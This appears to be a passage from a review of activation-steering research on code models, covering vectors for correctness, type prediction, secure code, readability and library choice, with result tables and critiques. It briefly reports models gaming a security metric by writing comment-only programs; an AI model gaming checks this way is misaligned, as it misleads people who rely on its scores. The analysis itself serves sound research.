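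They also tried a direction optimised to raise the probability of the tokens in the reference solutions. With this direction, the model solved 5 of 30 tasks, and only 9 of its programs compiled, compared with 26 without steering.

These results don't refute the ICML study, because the models differ in kind and the samples are small. Miglani and colleagues did examine Qwen2.5-Coder, but only to read correctness from it. On that model, the probe had a within-task AUC of 0.677, slightly lower than the 0.703 for the probability the model assigned to its own program. This is evidence against the ICML study's premise that token probabilities are largely disconnected from correctness.

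If one direction is too coarse, several might do better. For code that describes computer hardware, *CASS-RTL* (2026) replaces the single vector with a small set of directions from the attention heads that respond most to correctness.

### Restoring an answer the model already had

Steering has worked better on a narrower task, where the researchers knew the model could produce the right answer. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied type annotations, the optional labels in Python and TypeScript that state what kind of value a variable holds. In `def delta_x(p: Point, x: float)`, for example, the label `float` marks `x` as a decimal number. The model is given a program with one label missing and has to fill it in.

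Lucchetti and Guha started with real programs for which a model predicted a type label correctly. They then made edits that don't change how the program works, such as renaming a variable or a type, or deleting another label. They checked the model's prediction after each edit and stopped once it was wrong. In one case, they renamed a variable from `config` to `__tmp0`. The correct label was still `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values, but the model now predicted `Repository`.

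Each original program and its edited version form a contrast pair with the same correct answer. The researchers recorded the activation just before the missing label, took the difference between the originals' and edited versions' means over hundreds of pairs, and added it at five neighbouring layers. They tested five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 other edited programs that it had got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edit, steering in the middle layers restored the right label in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. When the edits only renamed types, the figure reached 80 per cent.

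Random vectors did much worse, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model enough to change a bad answer. Showing the model two solved examples in the prompt also almost always did worse. A vector from TypeScript programs worked nearly as well on Python as one from Python programs, and the reverse also held. These results are good evidence that the direction is causal and fairly general.

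Steering helped much less when the model's wrong answer was valid but vague, such as `any`, which permits every kind of value, or `dict` where the programmer had written the more exact `Config`. Over 70 combinations of model, language and type of edit, the correlation between steering accuracy and the share of labels counted as wrong that were in fact valid was −0.69. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that they found a way to switch on type prediction but not to control how precise the predicted type is.

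The experiment is a clear case of *eliciting* an ability. The model had given the right answer before the program was edited, and the edited program still contained all the information needed, so the vector only had to restore what a superficial change had disrupted. *Creating* an ability would mean getting a model to solve problems that it can't solve under any wording. A single vector is unlikely to do that, because it is the same for every program and can't contain the answer to any particular one. It's uncertain what the vector elicits in this experiment. Most of the models had seen the original files in training, so the vector may partly help them recognise a familiar file despite the changed names.

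A gain in pass@1 can mean that a vector gave the model a new ability, that it made the model use an existing ability more often, or both. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts and a vector raises that to 6. The model could already write the program, and the vector made it do so more often. The case for a new ability would be stronger if the model had failed in a thousand attempts and then began to succeed with the vector. Researchers could distinguish the two by reporting gains separately for tasks the model sometimes solves without the vector and tasks it never solves. On the evidence so far, it's reasonable to expect a correctness vector to help only with tasks the model already sometimes solves.

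Lucchetti and Guha tested steering only on programs the model had got wrong. Steering could therefore only help or have no effect, and the results can't show how many correct answers the same vector would make wrong.

### An early attempt against SQL injection

With many security faults, as with type prediction, models have learned the safe version but don't always write it. An early forum post, *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5*, describes an attempt to make use of this in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever the user typed, an attacker can type SQL that reads or changes data. The safe method puts a placeholder, often a question mark, in the query and sends the user's text separately.

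The post's author computed a vector from 22 pairs of prompts, one leading to safe code and the other to unsafe code, and tested it on 18 unfinished functions in several programming languages. Adding the vector at layer 23, near the end of the model, raised the number of safe completions from 6 to 15 of the 18. Another language model, told to ignore syntax errors, judged the completions, and the author checked its judgments for layer 23 by hand.

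The post's sample outputs suggest that the vector may mainly have made question marks more likely, which is a simpler explanation than a concept of safety. With a coefficient of 1, the model wrote a C# query containing a placeholder, but none of the code shown supplies a value for it. With a coefficient of 2, the query degenerated into a long repetition of "AND?". The method for choosing the layer also fits this explanation. The author copied the last token's activation from a safe run into an unsafe one and measured the effect on the next token. Near the end of the model, such a copy replaces almost everything that determines the next token, so late layers were bound to look important.

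### A security vector from two-way choices

Wendlinger and colleagues carried out a much larger study at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security, covering six models and comparing steering with several other methods. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) had already combined probing and steering for secure code.

The researchers built each contrast pair from a prompt that shows the model two programs, labelled (A) and (B), and asks which it would choose. In one example, both programs list the files in a folder that the user names. The insecure program pastes the user's text into a command line, so a user could add a second command that would also run. The secure one passes the text as a separate item, which the system doesn't interpret as a command. The researchers appended "(A)" to the prompt in one run and "(B)" in another, and recorded the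 activation at the letter each time. The vector is the average activation for the secure choice minus the average for the insecure one.

The two halves of a pair contain the same text except for one letter, and the secure program is (A) about half the time, so any effect of the letter itself averages out. But the activation at the letter may also reflect other differences between the two programs, such as whether the chosen one is longer. Wendlinger and colleagues suspect such noise in their Java data, where the secure and insecure versions differ by about 159 characters on average.

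The programs came from a public synthetic collection with more than 400 pairs each for Python, C++ and Java. About 50 pairs were enough, since the vector from the first 50 was about 99 per cent similar to the one from all the pairs.

In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for secure and insecure choices separated clearly at layer 15 but not at layers 5 or 25. The researchers then added the vector at one layer at a time and counted how often the model changed its choice between the programs. It did so often when the vector was added at layers 13 to 15, but rarely at early or late layers. Subtracting the vector changed more choices than adding it, so the model was easier to push towards insecure code than secure code.

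Wendlinger and colleagues also compared the vector with the activation at each token of a finished program. One example paired a function that stores passwords securely with a version that uses MD5, an outdated method. The three tokens whose activations best matched the vector were all in the secure function, while activations at tokens in the MD5 version pointed strongly the opposite way. The comparison supports the claim that activations differ measurably between secure and insecure code, which is more modest than their statement that models are often "aware" of security flaws as they write them.

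The models' activations also differ between kinds of vulnerability. A simple classifier could sort insecure programs into four groups, including improper memory handling and improper checks on input. The paper places this distinction in layers 20 to 25, later than the general distinction, but its classifier did best at layer 14. The F1 score (1 would be perfect) was 0.72 there and only 0.44 to 0.48 in layers 20 to 25.

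### Why the angles count against one quality direction

Wendlinger and colleagues also made a correctness vector to compare with the security vector. They inserted subtle bugs by hand into programs from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval, and repeated the two-way choice with a working and a broken version of each program. At layer 15, the cosine similarities between security and correctness vectors were 0.02 to 0.44, as mentioned in the first section. Security vectors from different programming languages, including Java, had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 with each other.

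The correctness pairs came from a different collection than the security pairs, which could lower the similarity on its own. To show how large this effect can be, the researchers computed the Python security vector from three different collections. The three versions had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 in StarCoder2-7B and 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B. A change of data alone could therefore explain even the lowest similarity between languages, which was 0.58 for Python and Java in Llama. The similarities between the security and correctness vectors were far below these ranges, at 0.30 in StarCoder2-7B and 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B.

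A cosine similarity of 0.02 means that a step of length 1 along the security direction moves the activation by only 0.02 along the correctness direction. If both were aspects of a single "quality" direction, the two vectors would point roughly the same way, as the security vectors for different languages do. Adding the two vectors to make a "quality" vector would combine them in a fixed ratio, so using it to make code more secure would also push on correctness by a set amount. Readability might need another vector.

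### Steering six models

In the steering experiments, Wendlinger and colleagues used only the security vector from Python, with a coefficient of 1 (one full difference in means). They added it at a single layer, to both the prompt tokens and the generated ones. The tasks came from CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 unfinished programs in Python and C/C++ that cover 34 types of vulnerability. Each task has tests that check whether the program works. Two static analysers, which search code for known faults without running it, check its security, and the program fails this check if either gives a warning.

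The main measure is secure-pass@1, the probability that a single attempt both works and passes the security check. It has the same formula as pass@1, except that only programs that meet both conditions count. It prevents the deception described in the first section, where a model "secures" its code by writing only comments. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | pass@1, unsteered | pass@1, vector added | secure-pass@1, vector subtracted | secure-pass@1, unsteered | secure-pass@1, vector added |
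|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.9 | 53.1 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 | 76.5 | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 | 84.4 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 | 65.7 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 |

Adding the vector raised secure-pass@1 in every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. Only StarCoder2's gain is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The vector affected how the models wrote new code, which was not guaranteed because it came from their judgments of finished programs.

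Subtracting the vector should lower the score, and in four models it did. In Llama-3.1 and CodeLlama the score rose slightly, by less than the uncertainty. Two other measures did fall in CodeLlama, as expected. The share of distinct, compilable programs that counted as secure fell from 69.2 to 61.3 per cent, and the share of working programs that were secure fell from 57.4 to 53.4 per cent. In Llama-3.1 neither measure changed by more than the uncertainty, so there is no sign that subtracting the vector at this coefficient had the intended effect on that model.

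Adding the security vector to Llama-3.1 also had an unusual effect. The model's secure-pass@1 rose mainly because more of its programs worked. Among the working programs, the share that were secure barely changed, from 61.5 per cent without steering to 61.9 per cent with it. The vector therefore improved correctness and did little for security, even though it is almost at right angles to the correctness vector. Perhaps it contains something besides security, such as a general tendency towards careful code. The case also shows that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to how steering along one will affect the other concept.

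Wendlinger and colleagues suggest that code models usually lose correctness when they gain security, whereas general models can gain both. CodeLlama fits this pattern, but DeepSeek-Coder does not, since its pass@1 rose by 4.1 points.

To check that the direction mattered, they also steered Llama-3.1 with five random vectors of the same length. Secure-pass@1 averaged 49.0 per cent, about the same as without steering. With larger coefficients for the security vector, the share of distinct, compilable programs that count as secure rose slowly, from 65.2 per cent without steering to 67.4 at α = 3. But secure-pass@1 peaked at 52.9 with α = 1 and fell to 48.4 at α = 3, below the unsteered score, because fewer programs worked. With negative coefficients, secure-pass@1 eventually fell too, to 47.6 at α = −2 and 45.5 at α = −3. The vector can therefore adjust security by degrees, but only a small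 positive coefficient improves security and correctness together.

One example suggests that strong steering also affects text other than code. When asked for advice on a local event, Llama-3.1 with α = 3 put more emphasis on choosing a safe location that complies with regulations. The effect was weaker with smaller coefficients.

### Steering compared with rules, retraining and comments

A programmer who wants secure code has other options, and Wendlinger and colleagues tested three. In constrained decoding, people write rules about code fragments that must or must not appear, and the sampling procedure enforces them. SafeCoder is a method of fine-tuning, which means training the model further, in this case on security data. The third option is the comment stressing security in front of the code. The researchers also combined each method with steering. On CodeGuard+, secure-pass@1 was as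 follows, in per cent:

| Model | Unsteered | Steering | Other method | Other method alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 52.9 | Constrained decoding | 59.2 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8 | 60.3 | Constrained decoding | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 42.1 | 48.2 | SafeCoder | 25.5 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2 | 48.7 | SafeCoder | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 52.9 | Comment | 46.2 | 49.2 |
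| StarCoder2-7B | 45.5 | 46.4 | Comment | 13.7 | 15.6 |

(For Mistral, the table above uses the steering result from the six-model experiment. The paper's own comparison gives 42.2 per cent, but all the figures in that row match those of CodeLlama without steering, apparently by mistake.)

Constrained decoding alone beat steering alone on both models. On Llama-3.1 it led by more than 6 points, about twice what steering added to the unsteered model's score. But its rules must exist before the model starts generating, so someone must know which vulnerability to expect in each task. Wendlinger and colleagues also found that constrained decoding returns no code if the required fragments are missing. Steering needs only one vector for all tasks and adds almost no computation.

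The other two methods mostly reduced correctness too much. SafeCoder cut CodeLlama's pass@1 from 68.1 to 35.0 per cent, leaving it far below the unmodified model on secure-pass@1. On Mistral, SafeCoder matched steering. Both models did worse with the security comment than with no intervention, and adding the vector as well recovered only a few points. The comment and the vector evidently have different effects, even if both are meant to make the model write secure code.

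Steering worked better on CWEval, a second benchmark with more than 100 tasks in Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript, which tests security by running the programs. Secure-pass@1, the share of attempts that are both correct and secure, rose from 13.6 to 16.8 per cent in Llama-3.1, from 16.8 to 20.1 in DeepSeek-Coder, from 17.0 to 18.9 in Mistral and from 19.0 to 20.1 in CodeLlama. Here steering alone also beat constrained decoding alone, which reached 15.9 per cent in Llama-3.1 and 19.2 in DeepSeek-Coder. The vector came from Python alone, so the gains are evidence that it generalises to other programming languages. They are small in absolute terms, and about four in five attempts were still incorrect, insecure or both.

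The security comment had one advantage on CWEval. With ten attempts per task, CodeLlama produced at least one program that was both correct and secure on 51.0 per cent of the tasks with the comment, compared with 41.7 per cent with steering and 38.9 per cent with neither. This helps if another tool can pick out the good program, but the comment does harm if the programmer uses the first suggestion.

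### Separate vectors for security and correctness

Wendlinger and colleagues extracted a correctness vector but never steered with it. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered with a safety vector and a correctness vector at once. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it write ten Python programs for each task. An analyser labelled each program safe or vulnerable, and the researchers paired safe and vulnerable programs from the same prompt. Both programs in a pair therefore come from the same model and task, unlike those in the correctness pairs built from reference solutions.

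They computed vectors for individual attention heads, of which this model has 1,024, and compared two ways of choosing the heads. The first trained a probe on each head's output and ranked the heads by probe accuracy. The second took the 256 best heads from that ranking, switched them off one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed. The two rankings were unrelated. For each type of vulnerability, the head with the greatest influence ranked roughly 64th or lower by probe accuracy. This resembles Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept isn't the best one for steering it, though here the difference is between heads rather than directions.

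When Yan and Yao steered the influential heads towards safety alone, vulnerabilities became rarer but correctness often fell. So they built a correctness vector from pairs of safe programs in which only one worked, and added it at the heads that most influenced correctness. The table gives the percentages of programs that the analyser flagged as vulnerable and that GPT-4.1 judged correct. Each cell lists the figures for the unsteered model, the safety vector alone and both vectors, in that order.

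| Type of vulnerability | Vulnerable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to forbidden files) | 32.9 / 27.1 / 30.0 | 72.9 / 54.3 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting (hostile scripts in web pages) | 54.9 / 17.6 / 3.9 | 90.2 / 78.4 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 33.3 / 37.2 | 25.5 / 9.8 / 27.5 |
| Unchecked security certificates | 5.9 / 7.8 / 7.8 | 41.2 / 60.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (loading data that can run code) | 64.7 / 19.6 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 54.9 / 94.1 |

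The result for unsafe deserialisation is the most dramatic in this area, with no flagged programs left and 94.1 per cent judged correct. But it rests on 51 questions, and Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the coefficients separately for each type of vulnerability, using the same questions that produced the scores. They acknowledge this and repeated the choice on separate data, after which steering still beat the unsteered model on four of the five types. By their statistical test, the improvement in the combined score was significant for three types.

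These results also call for caution because the analyser that judged the code can miss faults, so "0.0 per cent vulnerable" means only that it found none. For cross-site scripting, the benchmark also has tests that run the code, and the pass rate on them fell by 7.9 points under double steering. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, double steering improved the combined score on all five types, including path traversal, though again with settings tuned on the test questions.

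Yan and Yao also tested whether a single direction could represent code quality, by computing one vector from the difference between safe, correct programs and vulnerable, incorrect ones. Steering with this vector did worse than steering with separate safety and correctness vectors on all five types of vulnerability, and on three of them it broke down at moderate to high strength. The average cosine similarity between the safety and correctness vectors over all heads was between −0.16 and 0.08, which also suggests that they don't share a direction. The steering result is stronger evidence because it concerns what the model writes.

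Steering reduced vulnerabilities most where the safe and vulnerable programs differed in the same way across pairs. In unsafe deserialisation, the safe program typically replaces one dangerous function with another, and in cross-site scripting it usually adds a check. For path traversal and unchecked certificates, more than half of the pairs had no clear kind of fix, and steering achieved little. Five types of vulnerability are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches Miglani and colleagues' explanation for why they failed to steer a model towards correct code. A vector can promote a repair that is nearly the same in every program, but making code correct can take thousands of different repairs.

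If so, a vector for security in general should be weaker than one for a single type of fault. Wendlinger and colleagues' general vector gained at most 7.5 points across 34 types, and Llama-3.1 with this vector still wrote no secure programs for code injection or unsafe log entries. Yan and Yao's much larger effects required new pairs, heads and coefficients for each type. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) looks for changes that different repairs share within one area, the use of cryptographic functions, and reports that it is still unclear whether a vector for one type helps with another.

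## Adding vectors for readability and coding style

Tests can show whether a program works, and an analyser can at least search it for known security faults. Readability has no comparable check, because developers disagree about which of two working programs is easier to follow. Building a readability vector therefore requires first choosing a measurable proxy for readability.

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, chose comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity. Comment density is how much explanation accompanies the code, and good naming means giving functions and variables names that fit their purpose. Cyclomatic complexity is usually calculated as the number of decision points in a program plus 1. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) lists decision points as conditional statements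 such as `if`, loops such as `for` and `while`, and logical operators.

### Three contrast pairs from one program

The researchers took 300 tasks from MBPP, the collection of beginners' exercises on which MBPP+ is based, and made contrast pairs for each measure. One task asks for a function that reverses the order of the words in a text. The basic solution is a function called `reverse_words` with a single line, `return ' '.join(reversed(s.split()))`, which splits the text into words and joins them in reverse order.

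For comment density, the better program adds a comment above the same line to explain the three steps. For naming, the worse program calls the function `r_w`. For complexity, the worse program builds the reversed list in a `for` loop, which raises the cyclomatic complexity from 1 to 2.

The basic solution appears in all three pairs, as the better example for naming and complexity and the worse one for comments. The complexity pair is also debatable, since a beginner might find the loop easier to follow than three nested function calls.

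### Keeping the vectors apart

For each measure, Gao and colleagues started with nearly the same PCA method that Ribeiro and Devanbu used for correctness. PCA subtracts the average difference, which removes anything all the pairs share, so it can find a direction for comments only if some pairs differ in comments more than others do. Suppose three pairs differ by (1, 0), (2, 0) and (6, 0), where the first number corresponds to comments. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (3, 0), which still lie along the comment direction.

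The three vectors have to work together, and vectors extracted separately may overlap. Gao and colleagues therefore computed all three at once. Each vector had to capture as much of the variation in its own pairs as possible, on the condition that all three were at right angles to one another and had length one. To steer, they added them with separate coefficients:

a becomes a + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

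Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the directions for comments, naming and complexity, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set their strengths. A user who wants more comments but doesn't mind loops could raise c₁ and leave c₃ low.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, separate extraction gives the vectors (1, 0) for comments and (0.8, 0.6) for naming. A step of length 1 along the naming vector also moves the activation 0.8 along the comment vector. If both sets of pairs vary equally, the joint method turns the two vectors away from each other by about 27 degrees each, to (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). A simpler method would keep the comment vector and turn only the naming vector, but by 53 degrees, leaving it much further from the direction extracted from its own data.

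The new vectors are at right angles to each other, but each still moves the activation 0.45 along the other's original direction. This constraint therefore reduces their overlap but doesn't guarantee that their effects are separate. Similarly, a security vector in the Fraunhofer experiments improved correctness in Llama-3.1 even though it was almost at right angles to the correctness vector.

In two of their three models, Gao and colleagues also added the vectors at different layers. In the DeepSeek model, the complexity vector went into the last 21 layers, the naming vector into the 13 layers before those, and the comment vector into seven even earlier layers. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) had reported that merging several vectors into one was largely unsuccessful, but that adding them at different places was promising. Using different layers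 could therefore explain much of the success. The main experiments don't include a run with ordinary, overlapping vectors, which would show how much keeping the vectors at right angles contributes.

### Questions about code instead of code

The models were a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and CodeLlama-13B. In all of them, stronger steering raised the readability scores and tended to lower the correctness score. Gao and colleagues tried many combinations of coefficients and give one for each model as an example of a good balance:

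| Model | Comments (c₁) | Naming (c₂) | Complexity (c₃) | Reported loss of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.95% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.28% |

Although all the vectors have length one, their coefficients aren't directly comparable because the vectors act at different numbers of layers. In the DeepSeek model, the complexity vector acts at 21 layers and the comment vector at 7.

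The researchers measured these seemingly negligible losses in correctness with multiple-choice questions, not by running programs. They showed the model a task with four programs, labelled A to D, and asked which was correct. The loss of 0.79 per cent is a fall in its score on these questions. Choosing a letter takes one token, while writing a program can take hundreds, and a small disturbance could cause an error at any of them. A model could therefore keep its multiple-choice score and still write broken code more often. MBPP comes with tests, so the researchers could have had the steered models write programs for the tasks and reported pass@1.

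They measured readability with questions too, such as "Is the comment density of the following Python code high/low?" They describe the score in one place as the accuracy of the model's judgment and in another as the probability that its answer matches high comment density. By the second description, a vector that made the model call every program well commented would get a perfect score. Counting the comments and decision points in programs written by the steered model would have avoided this problem.

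Gao and colleagues reply that judging and generating improve together. They support this with the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable a program is under the model. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token, averaged over the program. They divided the value for readable programs by the value for unreadable ones, so a lower ratio means the model assigns relatively more probability to readable code. In the DeepSeek model, the ratio fell as the score on the yes-or-no questions rose. They also report statistically significant changes in all three models.

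This is useful evidence that the vectors do more than make the word "yes" more likely. However, the programs were fixed in advance, so the ratio measures preference between finished texts. The ratio can also improve when the model gets worse. Suppose the values are 0.9 for the readable program and 1.0 for the unreadable one, giving a ratio of 0.9. If steering raises them to 1.8 and 2.25, the ratio falls to 0.8, although the model assigns both programs much lower probabilities. Gao and colleagues treat likelihood as supplementary evidence, partly because it depends on program length and on tokens unrelated to readability.

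They also claim a mathematical limit on how much steering harms correctness. This would require a lower bound on the probability of a right answer after steering, but their theorem gives only an upper bound. For example, if the probability is 60 per cent without steering and the upper bound with steering is 50 per cent, the model must lose at least 10 percentage points, but a fall to 5 per cent would also satisfy the theorem.

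### Who decides what "up" means

Even if the vectors changed the model's own programs exactly as intended, someone would have to judge whether the programs had become more readable. Raising comment density, for example, doesn't necessarily make a program more readable. Many of the programs that StarCoder2-7B wrote after a security comment consisted only of comments, which is the highest density possible.

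Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, give a reason to doubt that more comments indicate better code. They looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how well the model's current attempt is going. In their training conversations, a model has to rewrite paragraphs to discover a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". For a paragraph that satisfies the rule, they took the average activation after the point where it does so and subtracted the average activation before that point.

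They then steered the model along this direction while it wrote ten programs for each of 225 interview-style problems from LeetCode. Steering towards "going well" produced shorter programs with fewer comments and type labels. Steering the other way, towards low confidence, produced longer programs with rambling comments about the model's reasoning. Correct programs also scored higher along this direction than versions with bugs, and programs with ordinary variable names scored higher than versions with single-letter names. Better names therefore go with fewer comments along this direction, whereas Gao and colleagues count both better names and more comments as improvements.

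When other language models judge code quality, confusing names affect their judgments more than missing comments do. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) reports 105 remarks about poor readability in the models' explanations for the original code, 99 after the comments were removed, and 561 after the names were made confusing. Judged this way, a comment vector would do little for readability. But the models' judgments may not be the right standard, since *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the agreement between language models' readability judgments and human ratings as moderate and variable.

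Although cyclomatic complexity is easy to count, it is hard to justify as a measure of readability. According to *Back to the Future*, it has no convincing link to the broader difficulty of software and rises strongly with the number of lines, which is often at least as good a measure. Adding a vector for low complexity might therefore only make programs shorter.

Comments also affect models that read the code later, sometimes for the worse. In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise comments from the activations of three 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They then switched the concept on for Java code without comments, or off for code with comments, while the models translated, completed or revised it. Performance changed by between −90 and +67 per cent, depending on the model and task. The experiment concerns comments in the model's input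 rather than its output, but it is another reason not to assume that more is better.

Gao and colleagues accept that readability is subjective. They describe four users who criticise the same program for different reasons, and changes that address the first three complaints still don't satisfy the fourth user. They respond by giving each vector its own coefficient, so that each user can choose a different mixture. But users can only choose how much of each vector to add. Whoever wrote the contrast pairs has already decided that a one-line solution is simpler than a loop, and a user who disagrees would need new pairs or a negative coefficient. Two groups that make different pairs for correctness can still check their results against the same tests, but for readability the pairs define the goal as well as the vector. A successful experiment can therefore show that the model follows the authors'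 scale, but not that the scale is right.

### Steering the choice of language and library

Some properties of code are matters of taste but still easy to check, such as which programming language or library a program uses. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied five such choices:

- Python or C++;
- PyTorch or TensorFlow, for machine learning;
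- NumPy or CuPy, for numerical work;
- Matplotlib or Seaborn, for charts;
- STL, which is C++'s standard library, or Boost, a collection of additional C++ libraries.

The researchers tested CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each library pair, they used ChatGPT to write 100 prompts that call for each option and 100 neutral ones. The prompts for Python and C++ came from an existing benchmark with 162 tasks. The researchers averaged the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt, then subtracted one option's mean from the other's. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and other settings, and tested on the other half.

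Without steering, the models usually chose Python and NumPy for neutral prompts and rarely produced C++, Boost or CuPy. Adding a vector shifted the choice towards the target in all three models. In CodeGemma, steering often determined the choice almost completely. Qwen responded about as strongly overall, but it was easier to steer towards common options than rare ones. The effect in Llama was weaker and less consistent. These comparisons are only qualitative because Rahman and colleagues present the success rates only in charts.

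They then steered against the user's explicit request, for example towards Python when the prompt asked for C++. The vectors often had an effect and sometimes overrode the request. Steering worked best towards PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less reliably towards Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. The overrides were strongest in Qwen, but Qwen also had the largest difference between targets.

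Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of the vector's strength by varying its coefficient from 1 to 4.5 for Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma. With larger coefficients, the model used the target library more often, but beyond what they call a moderate range, its output became increasingly repetitive or incomplete. They don't say where that range ends, and they tested only one pair of libraries in one model, so the results don't establish a safe coefficient for other cases.

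Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, identified the neuron (a single unit in an MLP) in Llama-3.2-3B that most strongly promotes the token for C++, and raised its activation by a fixed amount. They tested this on 84 scientific programming tasks, with 25 samples per task. C++ made up at most 10 per cent of the samples for any task before the change, but most of the samples for almost every task after it, often close to 100 per cent. The method was fragile, because the best neuron and the right size of increase depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

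### Why a library is easier to steer than quality

A choice of language or library can depend on a few tokens. In Sharma and Raman's experiment, the first two tokens of the output contained the label that marks the code as Python or C++. Once the model has written that label, it is likely to continue in the same language. An import line such as `import seaborn` has a similar effect. The vector therefore only has to change one early choice, because the model's ordinary ability to write consistent code keeps the later code in line with it. Correctness doesn't depend on a single token in this way, since the model can choose the right algorithm and still fail because of a loop limit thirty lines later.

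The push towards a library is also the same for every task, whereas different bugs need different repairs, as Miglani and colleagues argued when their correctness vector failed. A user can usually get Seaborn code by asking for it, so the model must already have an internal state that leads to it. Rahman and colleagues computed their vectors from prompts that call for one option or the other, so adding a vector may work much like adding the request, which would explain why the vector can compete with a contrary request in the prompt. Asking for correct code is less effective because the request doesn't contain the solution.

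By this reasoning, parts of readability should be steerable too. For example, a comment begins with a recognisable symbol, and Jiang and colleagues changed how many comments the model wrote. Steering the model to write helpful comments is harder, because whether a comment helps depends on what the program does and what the reader already knows.

The standard of success is also lower for libraries. Rahman and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-32B, decide which language or library each output used, so a broken Seaborn program still counts as a success. Sharma and Raman likewise did not test whether their steered programs worked. One program they print, steered from Python to C++, is meant to solve a set of equations with the iterative Gauss–Seidel method. The C++ function stores the solution in a local variable and returns nothing, so the result is lost. The unsteered Python version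 is also wrong, because its main loop never uses the right-hand side of the equations.

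## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Contrast pairs reflect their writer's idea of the concept, so a readability vector can encode a preference for one-line solutions. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations, without contrast pairs or labels. If one of those features tracked whether code is correct, it would be evidence that the model distinguishes correct code from incorrect code even when nobody has built that distinction into the examples.

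### How the training works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation a and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a copy of the activation, â:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and eᵢ is the vector with which the encoder detects it. Training also sets the offsets bᵢ and c. Because of the maximum, a strength is either zero or positive. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

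loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. Without the length factor, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

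Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The autoencoder can copy the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favors the single feature. Reducing its strength to 4.95 lowers the total loss slightly further, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. The penalty therefore makes an autoencoder use few features and set their strengths slightly too low.

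*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a collection of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. In this view, each feature has an encoder vector for detecting a concept and a decoder vector for steering it. Having separate vectors is useful because, in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best detector of a concept was never the best direction for steering it.

The training loss does not refer to human concepts. A feature gets into the dictionary if it helps to reconstruct many activations with few active features, so common concepts have an advantage. In their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A missing feature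 for correctness would therefore not prove that a model lacks the concept. The model might represent it with a combination of features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

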